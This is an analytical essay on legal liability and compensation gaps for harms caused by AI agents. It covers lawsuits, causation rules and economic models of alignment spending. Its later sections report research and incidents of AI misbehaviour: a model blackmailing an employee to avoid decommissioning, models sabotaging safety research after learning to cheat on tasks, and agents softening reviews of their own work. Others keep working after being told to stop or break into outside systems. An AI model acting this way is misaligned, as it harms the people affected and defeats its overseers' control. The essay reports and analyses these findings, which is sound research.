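The main loss from a near miss is often the time that public employees spend dealing with it. In the United States, governments usually can't recover the cost of that time. After railway tank cars of flammable gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona, the city evacuated the area and sued the railway for its expenses. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the public as a whole pays for emergency services, even if somebody's carelessness made them necessary.

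The court reasoned that taxpayers already share these costs, that people and businesses have arranged their affairs and insurance on that basis, and that a legislature can change the rule. Another argument is that people who expect a bill may be slower to call for help. For example, someone whose barbecue has set fire to a hedge might try to put it out alone to save money instead of phoning the fire brigade at once.

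Despite this rule, a government can generally sue for damage to its own property, just as a private owner can. Legislatures have also made exceptions. In California, anyone who negligently starts a wildfire may have to pay for putting it out. The federal Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, covers the reasonable extra costs that state and local governments incur in responding to a nuclear incident. It also covers such costs when they order a precautionary evacuation, even if no radiation escapes.

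A similar statute for AI agents would be one of the simpler ways to charge developers for near misses, because invoices and timesheets show what the response cost. The worry about discouraging calls for help applies to developers, since a company that expected to pay for the government's investigation might report a breach even later than OpenAI did. A legislature could charge only companies that fail to report a breach promptly, say within three days of discovering it. But companies might then avoid looking for breaches, so the law might also have to require them to check their logs.

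### Suing to stop a catastrophe

A court can sometimes order a defendant to stop before any harm occurs. For example, a homeowner can sue to stop a neighbour from digging a pit that would make the house collapse. In September 2026, as AI executives increasingly warned that their own technology could threaten humanity, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether anyone could sue to prevent that harm, and lawyers were sceptical.

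*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows some of the reasons. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted better safety measures. The judge dismissed the case but let him amend most of his claims. A threatened injury has to be "certainly impending", and Hunt had mostly listed things that AI "could" or "may" do to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture. He also had not shown that these harms would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. Finally, an order against OpenAI would have achieved little, because other companies with similar systems could have carried on.

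The judge cited an earlier decision in which a Californian court told people suing over AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

A better-prepared claimant could answer some of these points. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough to sue, and a claimant could cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. But that estimate concerns the whole future of AI, and a court would want evidence about what a particular company's next model is likely to do to the claimant. The objection that everyone is affected seems weaker for a deadly catastrophe than for Hunt's claims, because each death is a personal injury even if many others die too.

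On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on that date, and another to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI.

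The nonprofits suing AI companies to freeze new models rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, as does the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. That law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This argument is stronger in California's courts than in federal court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court accepted that an association's staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as a loss. The following year, in a case about an abortion drug, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue simply by spending money to oppose something.

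Suing five developers at once also partly answers the objection that rivals would carry on, though it does not affect developers in China. The harder problem is whether a court can grant the order. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the complaint has substantial evidence of safety problems, but says this is different from proving that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. This seems right. A judge would be much more comfortable ordering a company to keep its test agents off the internet, because that order is specific and closely related to what went wrong.

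### When nobody knows who the victims are

Suppose a hospital's agent leaks the identity numbers of 100,000 patients. In a normal year, 2,000 of them would suffer identity fraud, losing $1,000 each. In the year after the leak, 2,600 do. The leak almost certainly caused about 600 of the frauds, but nobody can tell which of the 2,600 they were.

Courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the claimant's loss. For each of the 2,600 victims, the chance that the leak caused the fraud is 600 / 2,600 = 23%, so they all lose and the hospital pays nothing. If fraud had risen to 5,000 cases, the chance would be 3,000 / 5,000 = 60%. All 5,000 victims could then win, and the hospital would pay for every fraud although it caused only 3,000. American courts reason similarly about toxic chemicals when they ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease.

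There are two main alternatives. A court could pay each fraud victim in proportion to the probability that the leak was responsible, or pay everyone whose number leaked for the added risk:

| Rule | Hospital pays if frauds rise to 2,600 | Hospital pays if frauds rise to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment if the leak was more likely than not the cause | $0 | $5 million |
| Payment in proportion to probability | $600,000 (about $231 per fraud victim) | $3 million ($600 per fraud victim) |
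| Payment to everyone for added risk | $600,000 ($6 per patient) | $3 million ($30 per patient) |
| *Loss the leak actually caused* | *$600,000* | *$3 million* |

Both alternatives give the hospital the right incentive, but they don't compensate people very accurately. The 600 real victims receive only a fraction of their losses, and many others are paid for losses the leak did not cause. Paying every patient $6 would also require a class action or something similar.

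Both also depend on a reliable estimate of how much fraud there would have been without the leak. If there are 2,000 cases in an average year, an increase of 600 is easy to see, but an increase of 60 would be hard to distinguish from chance because the count can easily vary by that much from year to year. Thousands of agents that each cause a little harm could therefore cause a lot in total without anyone being able to prove it.

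Courts rarely adopt these rules openly, but settlements sometimes have similar results. In 1984, chemical companies agreed to pay $180 million to Vietnam veterans over the herbicide Agent Orange, although individual veterans could not prove it had made them ill. Much of the money went to disabled veterans and the families of those who had died. They did not have to prove what had caused each illness or death.

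Many American courts do accept a related idea in medicine, called loss of chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer, and the jury found that the man originally had a 37.5% chance of survival. Under the usual test, his family would have received nothing for his death, since he would probably have died anyway. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award of 37.5% of the full $875,000, or $328,125. A patient could make the same argument if an agent that sorts test results marked their scan as routine by mistake.

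English law is less generous. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. German law does not normally compensate for a lost chance either, but after a gross medical error the doctor has to prove that the error did not cause the injury. If the doctor can't, the patient receives full compensation.

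The loss-of-chance doctrine would not help the fraud victims much, because it applies mainly to a known patient whose treatment went wrong, and courts have mostly kept it within medicine.

### Things that nobody owns

If an oil spill kills seabirds on the open sea, the birds have no owner who can sue. US law solves this by appointing trustees. Under the Oil Pollution Act and a similar statute on hazardous waste, federal, state and tribal officials can claim on the public's behalf for damage to natural resources. They have to spend the money on restoring or replacing those resources. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for such restoration.

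Trustees can usually claim the cost of restoration, the value the public loses until restoration is complete, and the cost of assessing the damage. Market prices measure these losses poorly. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would often have limited trustees to the market value of what was lost. The court pointed out that, under the rule, a dead fur seal would be worth about $15, the market price of its pelt.

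One alternative is to ask people what they would pay to prevent the damage. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, researchers surveyed American households. The median answer was about $31 per household, which implied a total of $2.8 billion. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million. Such surveys can be unreliable. In one experiment, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

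Trustees therefore often require an equivalent amount of restoration instead of putting a price on nature. If a spill ruins 100 acres of marsh for ten years, the company might have to create new marsh that provides the same 1,000 acre-years, adjusted for delay.

This method could work quite well for a digital resource. Suppose agents make a public archive unusable for three months, and the archive normally gets 2 million useful visits a month. A trustee could require the developer to repair the archive and pay for improvements that produce 6 million extra useful visits, without anyone having to decide how much each reader had lost.

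At present no trustee could make such a claim, because both statutes cover only damage to things like land, wildlife and water caused by oil or hazardous substances. Hunt tried to use a broader doctrine, under which Hawaii's government holds natural resources in trust for the public. The judge permanently dismissed that part of the case because the doctrine imposes duties on the state, not on private companies.

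A legislature could create trustees to sue over harm to listed resources, such as public archives, official statistics or scientific databases. The main danger is that trustees' powers could be misused for political ends, as a legal duty to be truthful could be. It would therefore be safer to let trustees sue only when AI agents delete or alter records, or stop people from using them.

People who are not yet born have even less protection. *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991) concerned a girl born prematurely with disabilities, allegedly because her grandmother had taken the drug DES. New York's highest court rejected her claim against the manufacturers, partly to limit liability for effects that could continue for generations.

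Even if trustees could sue for future people, the damages would depend heavily on how a court valued distant losses. Trustees for natural resources commonly discount future losses by 3% a year. At that rate, $1 billion of harm 200 years from now is worth about $2.7 million today, compared with about $137 million at 1%.

### Catastrophes beyond any lawsuit

Some disasters are too large or too disruptive for victims to collect anything from those responsible. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant spread radioactive material across Europe, and farmers as far away as Britain could not sell their sheep. No country brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, and any compensation the farmers received came from their own governments.

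An AI catastrophe could also leave victims unable to get compensation if the developer was bankrupt or outside their courts' jurisdiction, or if nobody could work out whose agent was responsible. In the most extreme case, nobody would be left alive to make a claim.

Developers' staff would also suffer in such a catastrophe, which gives them a strong reason to avoid one regardless of the law. But this may not be enough if each company believes that its rivals will go ahead anyway. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because they will have hesitated least.

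Trout proposes strict liability for the developers of the most advanced models when an event causes catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. Victims of a near miss would then not have to prove that the developer was careless. If the Medicare breach met the definition, which might depend on whether the portal counted as critical infrastructure, OpenAI would have to pay the agency's actual losses. It still wouldn't have to pay for the expected harm, which was 100 times larger than the actual losses in the invented example above. Some scholars would therefore add punitive damages to such claims.

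Trout would also cap liability to keep the risk insurable, suggesting that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. That argument is reasonable for most accidents but less convincing for a catastrophe nobody could repair, because having developers do less of the most dangerous work might be worthwhile.

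## How much does unpaid harm reduce spending on alignment?

A developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm its agents cause has less reason to spend money preventing it. In the standard economic model of accidents, the size of this effect depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, any shortfall in what the developer pays reduces its spending on prevention. Under negligence, a moderate shortfall may make no difference, but a larger one can sharply reduce spending. Studies of other industries suggest that companies often respond to liability, though not always.

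### The accident model

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Economists later expressed this idea as a mathematical model, which Shavell (2005) sets out in *Liability for Accidents*. A developer spends x on alignment, and with probability p(x) its agent causes an accident that does harm H. Spending more lowers this probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The cost to society is the spending plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H, and the best x minimises this total.

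Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm. Without alignment work, the chance of an accident is 10%, and every $6.9 million spent on that work halves it. (These invented numbers correspond to p(x) = 0.1·exp(−x/10), where x is spending in millions of dollars.) The first $6.9 million prevents $50 million of expected harm, the second prevents $25 million and the third $12.5 million. A fourth would prevent only $6.25 million, which is less than it costs. The best amount to spend is $23.0 million, where one more dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. The chance of an accident is then 1%, which leaves $10 million of expected harm.

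Unlike society, the developer counts only the harm it expects to pay for. The recovery share, r, is the fraction of the harm caused that the responsible party expects to pay for. Under strict liability, the developer minimises x + r·p(x)H. If r = 1, this matches society's calculation and the developer spends $23.0 million. If r = 0.2, the first $6.9 million saves it $10 million in expected damages, but another $6.9 million would save it only $5 million. So it stops at $6.9 million, which leaves $50 million of expected harm. If r is 0.1 or less, no alignment spending pays for itself, and the expected harm stays at $100 million.

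The developer's expected damages are $10 million whether r is 1 or 0.2, because at 0.2 it has five times as many accidents but pays a fifth as much for each. Two developers with the same expected damages can therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

The figures depend on how quickly alignment work reduces accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes a different curve, on which accidents fall as a power of the amount of safety-training data, much as a model's other errors tend to. If expected harm were inversely proportional to spending, a developer with r = 0.2 would spend 45% of the best amount, and one with r = 0.1 would spend 32%. A low recovery share would still reduce spending, but not to zero.

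### Why the recovery share can be low

A claim has to pass several steps, so r is roughly the product of the fractions that pass each one. Suppose the law recognises 40% of the harm from an agent's accident, and the rest is pure economic loss to strangers. Victims sue over 80% of the recognised losses and win 75% of the time. Then r = 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.24, and under strict liability the developer spends $8.8 million on alignment. If courts began to recognise the whole loss, r would rise to 0.6 and spending to $17.9 million.

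The same reform might not increase spending on alignment if another step is the main limit on compensation. Suppose the losses are so small that victims sue over only 10% of them. Recognising the whole loss then raises r from 0.03 to 0.075. Victims of any given accident receive two and a half times as much on average, but the developer still spends nothing on alignment.

When several companies could have prevented the harm, a court may also divide the damages among them. If a developer and a deployer each pay half under strict liability, each has the same incentive as a company with r = 0.5, even though the victims are fully compensated. Shavell shows that a negligence rule avoids this problem, because a careless company must pay for the whole loss if the other was careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies his analysis to the long chain of companies behind an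 agent and observes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided how to allocate liability among them.

### Negligence can tolerate a gap, up to a point

Under negligence, a developer that takes due care pays no damages. Suppose courts set due care at the best amount, $23.0 million. If a developer with r = 0.5 ignored the standard, it would spend $16.1 million and expect to pay $10 million in damages, for a total of $26.1 million, so complying is cheaper. With r = 0.3, ignoring the standard costs $11.0 million plus $10 million in expected damages, or $21.0 million in total, so the developer ignores it. The two options cost the same when r is about 0.37.

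| Recovery share | Spending under strict liability | Expected harm | Spending under negligence | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.0m | $10m | $23.0m | $10m |
| 0.5 | $16.1m | $20m | $23.0m | $10m |
| 0.3 | $11.0m | $33m | $11.0m | $33m |
| 0.2 | $6.9m | $50m | $6.9m | $50m |
| 0.1 or less | $0 | $100m | $0 | $100m |

A gap that reduces r from 1 to 0.4 therefore leaves alignment spending unchanged under negligence. If r then falls just below 0.37, spending drops suddenly from $23.0 million to $13.0 million, and expected harm rises from $10 million to $27 million. Somebody who studied only the reduction from 1 to 0.4 might wrongly conclude that compensation doesn't matter to developers.

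This tolerance depends on how courts measure damages. It arises because a developer that falls slightly short of due care becomes liable for the whole accident, even though 1% of the time the accident would have happened with due care. If a court makes the careless developer pay only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, liability no longer jumps at the due-care line. Cutting a dollar from alignment then adds less than a dollar to the damages the developer pays whenever r is below 1, so spending falls exactly as it does under strict liability.

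Shavell uses the first measure because courts often can't tell what would have happened with due care. That may be less true of AI agents, because a developer could sometimes rerun the task with the missing safeguard in place and show that the agent would have failed anyway. If courts accepted such evidence, negligence would lose much of its advantage.

A negligence rule also works only as well as the standard of care that courts set. If juries are likely to misjudge how careful a developer was, the developer may spend more than due care requires to avoid being found liable. If courts set the standard too low, the developer will do only what they require. The standard also can't include precautions that courts can't observe. A court can check whether a company ran a particular safety test, but not how hard its researchers thought about a strange result. Strict liability rewards both, which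 seems a considerable advantage because so much alignment work consists of judgement.

### Developers that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one. In the example above, a start-up with assets of $200 million would spend $6.9 million under strict liability, the same as if r were 0.2.

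Negligence again does better than strict liability, within limits. A developer with $400 million would take full due care under negligence but would spend only $13.9 million under strict liability. The risk of bankruptcy also slightly encourages spending on alignment, because victims can't take money a company has already spent. This makes precautions cheaper for a company that an accident would bankrupt, but by at most 10 cents on the dollar when the chance of an accident is at most 10%.

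The effect of limited assets can't simply be multiplied by the effects of the other steps, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company with $200 million has the same incentive whether the law lets victims claim $200 million of their losses or the full $1 billion, so making the law more generous to victims would not change its behaviour. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish companies that can't pay from companies that nobody catches. Higher damages can make up for a low chance of being caught, but they have no effect on a company that is already unable to pay.

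The number of developers in this position depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. He thought many start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Such estimates go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October 2026 stock market filing as showing $131 billion on hand, but also about $800 billion committed to computing power.

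The largest developers could pay for most accidents, but not necessarily for a catastrophe. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, say damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, for example if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 26% of a $500 billion loss, even if none of it went to other creditors. Users are often much poorer than developers. Weil and colleagues point out that a terrorist group that misused a model would have few assets a court could reach, and that a lawsuit would not deter it anyway.

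The simple model probably exaggerates the problem for a promising start-up. If the company has $200 million in the bank but investors value it at $5 billion because of the profits they expect, bankruptcy would cost its owners far more than $200 million. Trout makes a similar objection, adding that founders care about things other than money. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

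### Deploying too many agents

Unpaid harm affects how much risky activity companies undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. In Shavell's example, an electric company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company could lose only its $100 million.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example would earn its developer $30 million before alignment costs and damages. With the best precautions, the agent would cost society $23.0 million in alignment work and $10 million in expected harm, or $33.0 million in total. It isn't worth launching, and a strictly liable developer that expects to pay in full won't launch it. If r = 0.2, the developer's costs are only $16.9 million, so it launches the agent and makes $13.1 million. Society loses $26.9 million, because the agent earns $30 million but costs $56.9 million.

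Negligence does not solve this problem even when r = 1. The developer spends $23.0 million on due care, pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and makes $7.0 million from an agent that costs society more than it earns. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules by counting the benefits of an activity as well as its accidents. Courts rarely ask whether a company should have engaged in an activity at all, so negligence tends to allow too much of it.

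Ramakrishnan nevertheless prefers negligence, partly because AI may benefit people who don't pay for it. If the agent also gave the public $10 million of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, it would be worth launching, since its total benefits of $40 million would exceed its total costs of $33.0 million. The developer would launch it under negligence but would still abandon it under strict liability. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on whether an agent does more unpaid good than unpaid harm, which probably varies a great deal between, for example, a medical research agent and one that sends marketing emails.

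### What the model assumes

H in these calculations is the loss to society. When rivals gain some of what the victims lose, as in the earlier hotel example, society loses less than the victims do, so a recovery share below 1 may be about right.

They also assume that the developer knows how likely an accident is. A developer that believes the risk is a tenth of its true size behaves as if r were 0.1, even if it expects to pay every victim in full, so it would spend nothing in the example above. Better information would help, but Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from looking for poorly understood risks and telling others about them, because what they find could be used against them in court. If so, increasing r could lead a developer to spend more on known dangers but avoid research that might reveal new ones.

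Another assumption is that damages are the developer's only reason to prevent accidents. An accident can also drive away customers, and the prospect of losing $100 million in business has the same effect on alignment spending as adding 0.1 to r. Shavell finds that when customers can see how risky each company's product is, competition produces the right level of care without any liability. If customers know only the industry's average risk, a company can't charge more for being safer, and without liability it takes no care. Buyers of AI agents are probably somewhere in between.

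In Tsoy's model, businesses that build on a developer's AI bear the cost of its accidents and pay more for a safer one. But the developer has to bargain with them over the price and gets only part of the benefit, so it may still spend too little on safety. The model covers fairly small accidents that cost those businesses money, but not catastrophes. Strangers have even less influence than these businesses because they buy nothing from the developer. An unpaid loss to a stranger is therefore likely to weaken the developer's incentives more than a liability cap in a well-informed customer's contract.

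Finally, the model includes only one developer. Trout thinks competition for market share and rivals' ability to copy basic safety research are bigger problems than developers' inability to pay. If a developer pays for research that makes every company's agents safer, it receives only part of the benefit, even when r = 1. Better compensation would increase its spending, but not to the level that is best for society.

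### Do other industries respond to liability?

The best evidence about companies that can't pay comes from oil and gas. Texas once let many small producers drill without setting money aside, so a producer could leave behind a polluting well and go bankrupt. In the early 2000s the state began to require financial guarantees from all of them. Using state data, the economist Judson Boomhower (2019) found that small producers' environmental records then improved substantially and they produced less, while most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Both changes fit Shavell's theory. The study is fairly convincing because the change came from a new law and not from the producers' own choices, but its results may not carry over to AI, since aligning an agent is harder than sealing an old well.

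Companies can also respond to liability by shielding their assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) compared American industries with different levels of long-term hazard to workers. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with little money. Higher damages would then lead developers to create more subsidiaries rather than do more alignment work, unless courts made the parent company pay.

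Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) studied manufacturers' spending on research and development, which is closer to alignment spending. At the average level of liability costs, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%. At very high levels, liability reduced research spending, perhaps because companies abandoned risky products. Companies that faced more liability may have differed in other ways, and not all of the research was about safety. But the link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid claims over defective designs.

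Medicine offers a more direct test of what happens when the recovery share falls. Between 2003 and 2005, five American states capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals there with hospitals in other states and found that patient safety gradually declined after the caps, even though insurers pay most malpractice damages. If the result carries over to AI, liability caps could make developers less careful even when insurance covers most of the damages they owe.

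Other evidence gives less support to liability. In a sceptical article on product liability that Trout cites, Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell looked at makers of small aircraft, whose liability costs rose enormously in the 1970s and 1980s with no clear effect on accident rates. They suggest that regulators and worried customers already gave manufacturers strong reasons to build safe products. Agents that harm strangers are different, because the strangers are not customers and, in most countries, no regulator checks an agent before its release as aviation authorities check an aircraft.

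## Does liability for some harms protect people from the others?

A developer has to decide how much to spend on alignment and which problems to spend it on. It might have to pay when its agent destroys a customer's property, but never when the agent fills a reference site with junk. Liability for the property damage could either help protect the site or leave it worse off. If both misbehaviours have a common cause inside the model, a developer that removes the cause to avoid lawsuits also protects the site. But if fixing only the behaviour that leads to lawsuits is cheaper, the developer will do that, and may even take staff off the other problem.

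The evidence so far suggests that alignment work can protect people from harms nobody pays for, but usually only if the developer aims for a broad effect and checks for it.

### Spillover and diversion

Suppose an agent does $100 million of property damage a year, which the developer pays for in full, and $100 million of harm to public websites, which the developer doesn't pay for. Both happen because the agent ignores limits that get in the way of its task. Retraining it to respect limits costs $30 million and prevents 80% of both harms. The developer could instead write a separate rule for each kind of property, but that would cost $50 million and prevent 80% of the property damage and none of the harm to websites. Retraining is cheaper, so the developer chooses it, and harm to websites falls by $80 million a year even though the developer isn't liable for it.

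Suppose that a simple filter, which stops the agent from deleting customers' files, prevents the same 80% of the property damage for $10 million. The developer gains $70 million from the filter and only $50 million from retraining, so it installs the filter. That leaves only $20 million of property damage, and retraining no longer pays for itself, even though it would still prevent $16 million of property damage and $80 million of damage to websites.

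The websites in this example are no worse off than before, but the multitask problem could make them worse off. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, employees move their effort to those tasks. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

Suppose a developer has 100 alignment researchers and cares enough about its reputation to assign half to preventing property damage and half to preventing damage to websites. Each half prevents $50 million of harm. A court then makes the developer liable for property damage, so the developer moves 40 researchers from websites to property. The easiest property problems are already solved, so the 90 researchers now working on them prevent only $65 million of damage, while the ten left on websites prevent $15 million.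 The new liability has increased total harm, because the amount prevented has fallen from $100 million to $80 million. This could not happen if the developer hired 40 more people instead, so diversion is a bigger worry when good researchers are scarce.

### Does alignment training carry over to other behaviour?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional dilemmas where a model can achieve its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the model learns that the company is about to decommission it and that the employee responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Two other tests let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

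The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
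| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the best evidence for spillover. In those training conversations, a person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet training on them improved what the model did when it had to act itself. The model also did best on an automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on the separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Similarly, a developer that trained only against the behaviour described in a lawsuit could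 stop the lawsuits without removing the cause of the behaviour.

The broader training also needed only about 1/28 as much text as the narrow training that worked equally well, so a narrow fix is not always cheaper. But text is probably a small part of the cost. The researchers had to test many datasets, and details mattered a lot. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. A developer that only wanted to pass the tests would have had little reason to keep experimenting. Now that Anthropic has published the method, other developers can copy it for much less than it cost to find.

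These results come from one company's models and a few fictional scenarios, and other results are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the improvement lasted through later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training on documents about a model's intended values can change what it learns afterwards, so that two models with identical later training adopt different values.

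OpenAI's researchers had less success with a similar method, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They trained one model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. The two scored about the same on realistic tests of chatbots and agents. The documents about misaligned AI did make the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear once the model learned to reason.

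Lindsey (2026) is also fairly pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, because the advice conversations were the best of many attempts.

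### Bad behaviour can spread

Training a model to behave badly in one area sometimes makes it behave badly in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then gave alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character that would secretly write insecure code.

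OpenAI researchers later found a pattern inside such a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and training on a few hundred good examples was enough to make the model behave well again. The pattern is very close to the common cause that the optimistic prediction depends on.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that when AI agents ask other agents to review their work, they sometimes write instructions that make the review less critical. It tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to downplay problems. If that is right, a developer that fixed the tendency after a customer sued over one cover-up would also prevent many other cover-ups.

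But a fix may not work in every setting where the problem appears. Also in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had then begun to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training, which uses chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that faces lawsuits mainly over chatbots could easily make the same mistake of fixing a model's behavior only in chats.

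None of these experiments compared harms that lead to lawsuits with harms that don't. A useful experiment would test whether training an agent not to deceive customers also makes it less likely to vandalise a wiki.

### What changed after the chatbot suicide suits

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily. The company announced new safety measures the same day, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a helpline and a notice after an hour of use. It later built a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

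Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company admitted that day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls the following month. In October it described an update to ChatGPT, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. By its own measurements, the update reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80% in conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

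Most of these changes are narrow. An age limit or a pop-up about self-harm doesn't help a lonely adult who trusts a chatbot more than his friends. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance could help him even though he would probably have no legal claim, which makes it an example of spillover.

It is hard to know how much of this the lawsuits caused. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and Character.AI mentioned regulators' questions and news reports when it announced its age limit.

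The suits had no obvious benefit for people harmed by agents. OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki and broke into Hugging Face within a year of the Raines' lawsuit. But these incidents don't show that the suits diverted effort from agents to chatbots. OpenAI had loosened the rules for some of its test agents, and there is no public evidence that it moved researchers from one to the other.

### Does liability discourage research into risks?

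Suppose a developer suspects that its agent sometimes keeps working after a user tells it to stop. It runs tests, finds that this happens once in 2,000 tasks, and releases the agent anyway. A victim can use the tests to show that the agent does this and that the developer knew. Proof that the developer knew may also entitle her to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. If the developer had never run the tests, she would have had to prove everything herself.

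Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore rewards ignorance. Testing can also help a company in court, since it is evidence of reasonable care. OpenAI, for example, has defended itself against the Raines partly by saying it tested GPT-4o thoroughly. But a company can't know in advance whether its tests will help or hurt its case.

Makers of drugs and cars face a similar temptation, but regulators make them test their products and report problems. AI developers are subject to much less regulation of this kind. They also employ most of the people who understand the technology, so if they don't look for a new risk, perhaps nobody will.

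Switching to strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because the victim still has to prove what caused her loss. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that can either run a model on its own servers, where it can keep logs, or let anyone download it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was involved, so the developer may face less liability for the riskier release. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will consider it careless to have released the model for download.

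There is some evidence of this effect in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to data breaches and found that companies often put lawyers in charge of investigations to keep the findings out of court. The lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a report, which made it harder to learn from the breach.

AI companies nevertheless publish a good deal about their own failures. Anthropic published the blackmail results and disclosed the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was unlikely to owe damages for either. Compensation gaps may therefore make it easier for developers to disclose failures, and closing a gap could make them more secretive about that kind of harm.

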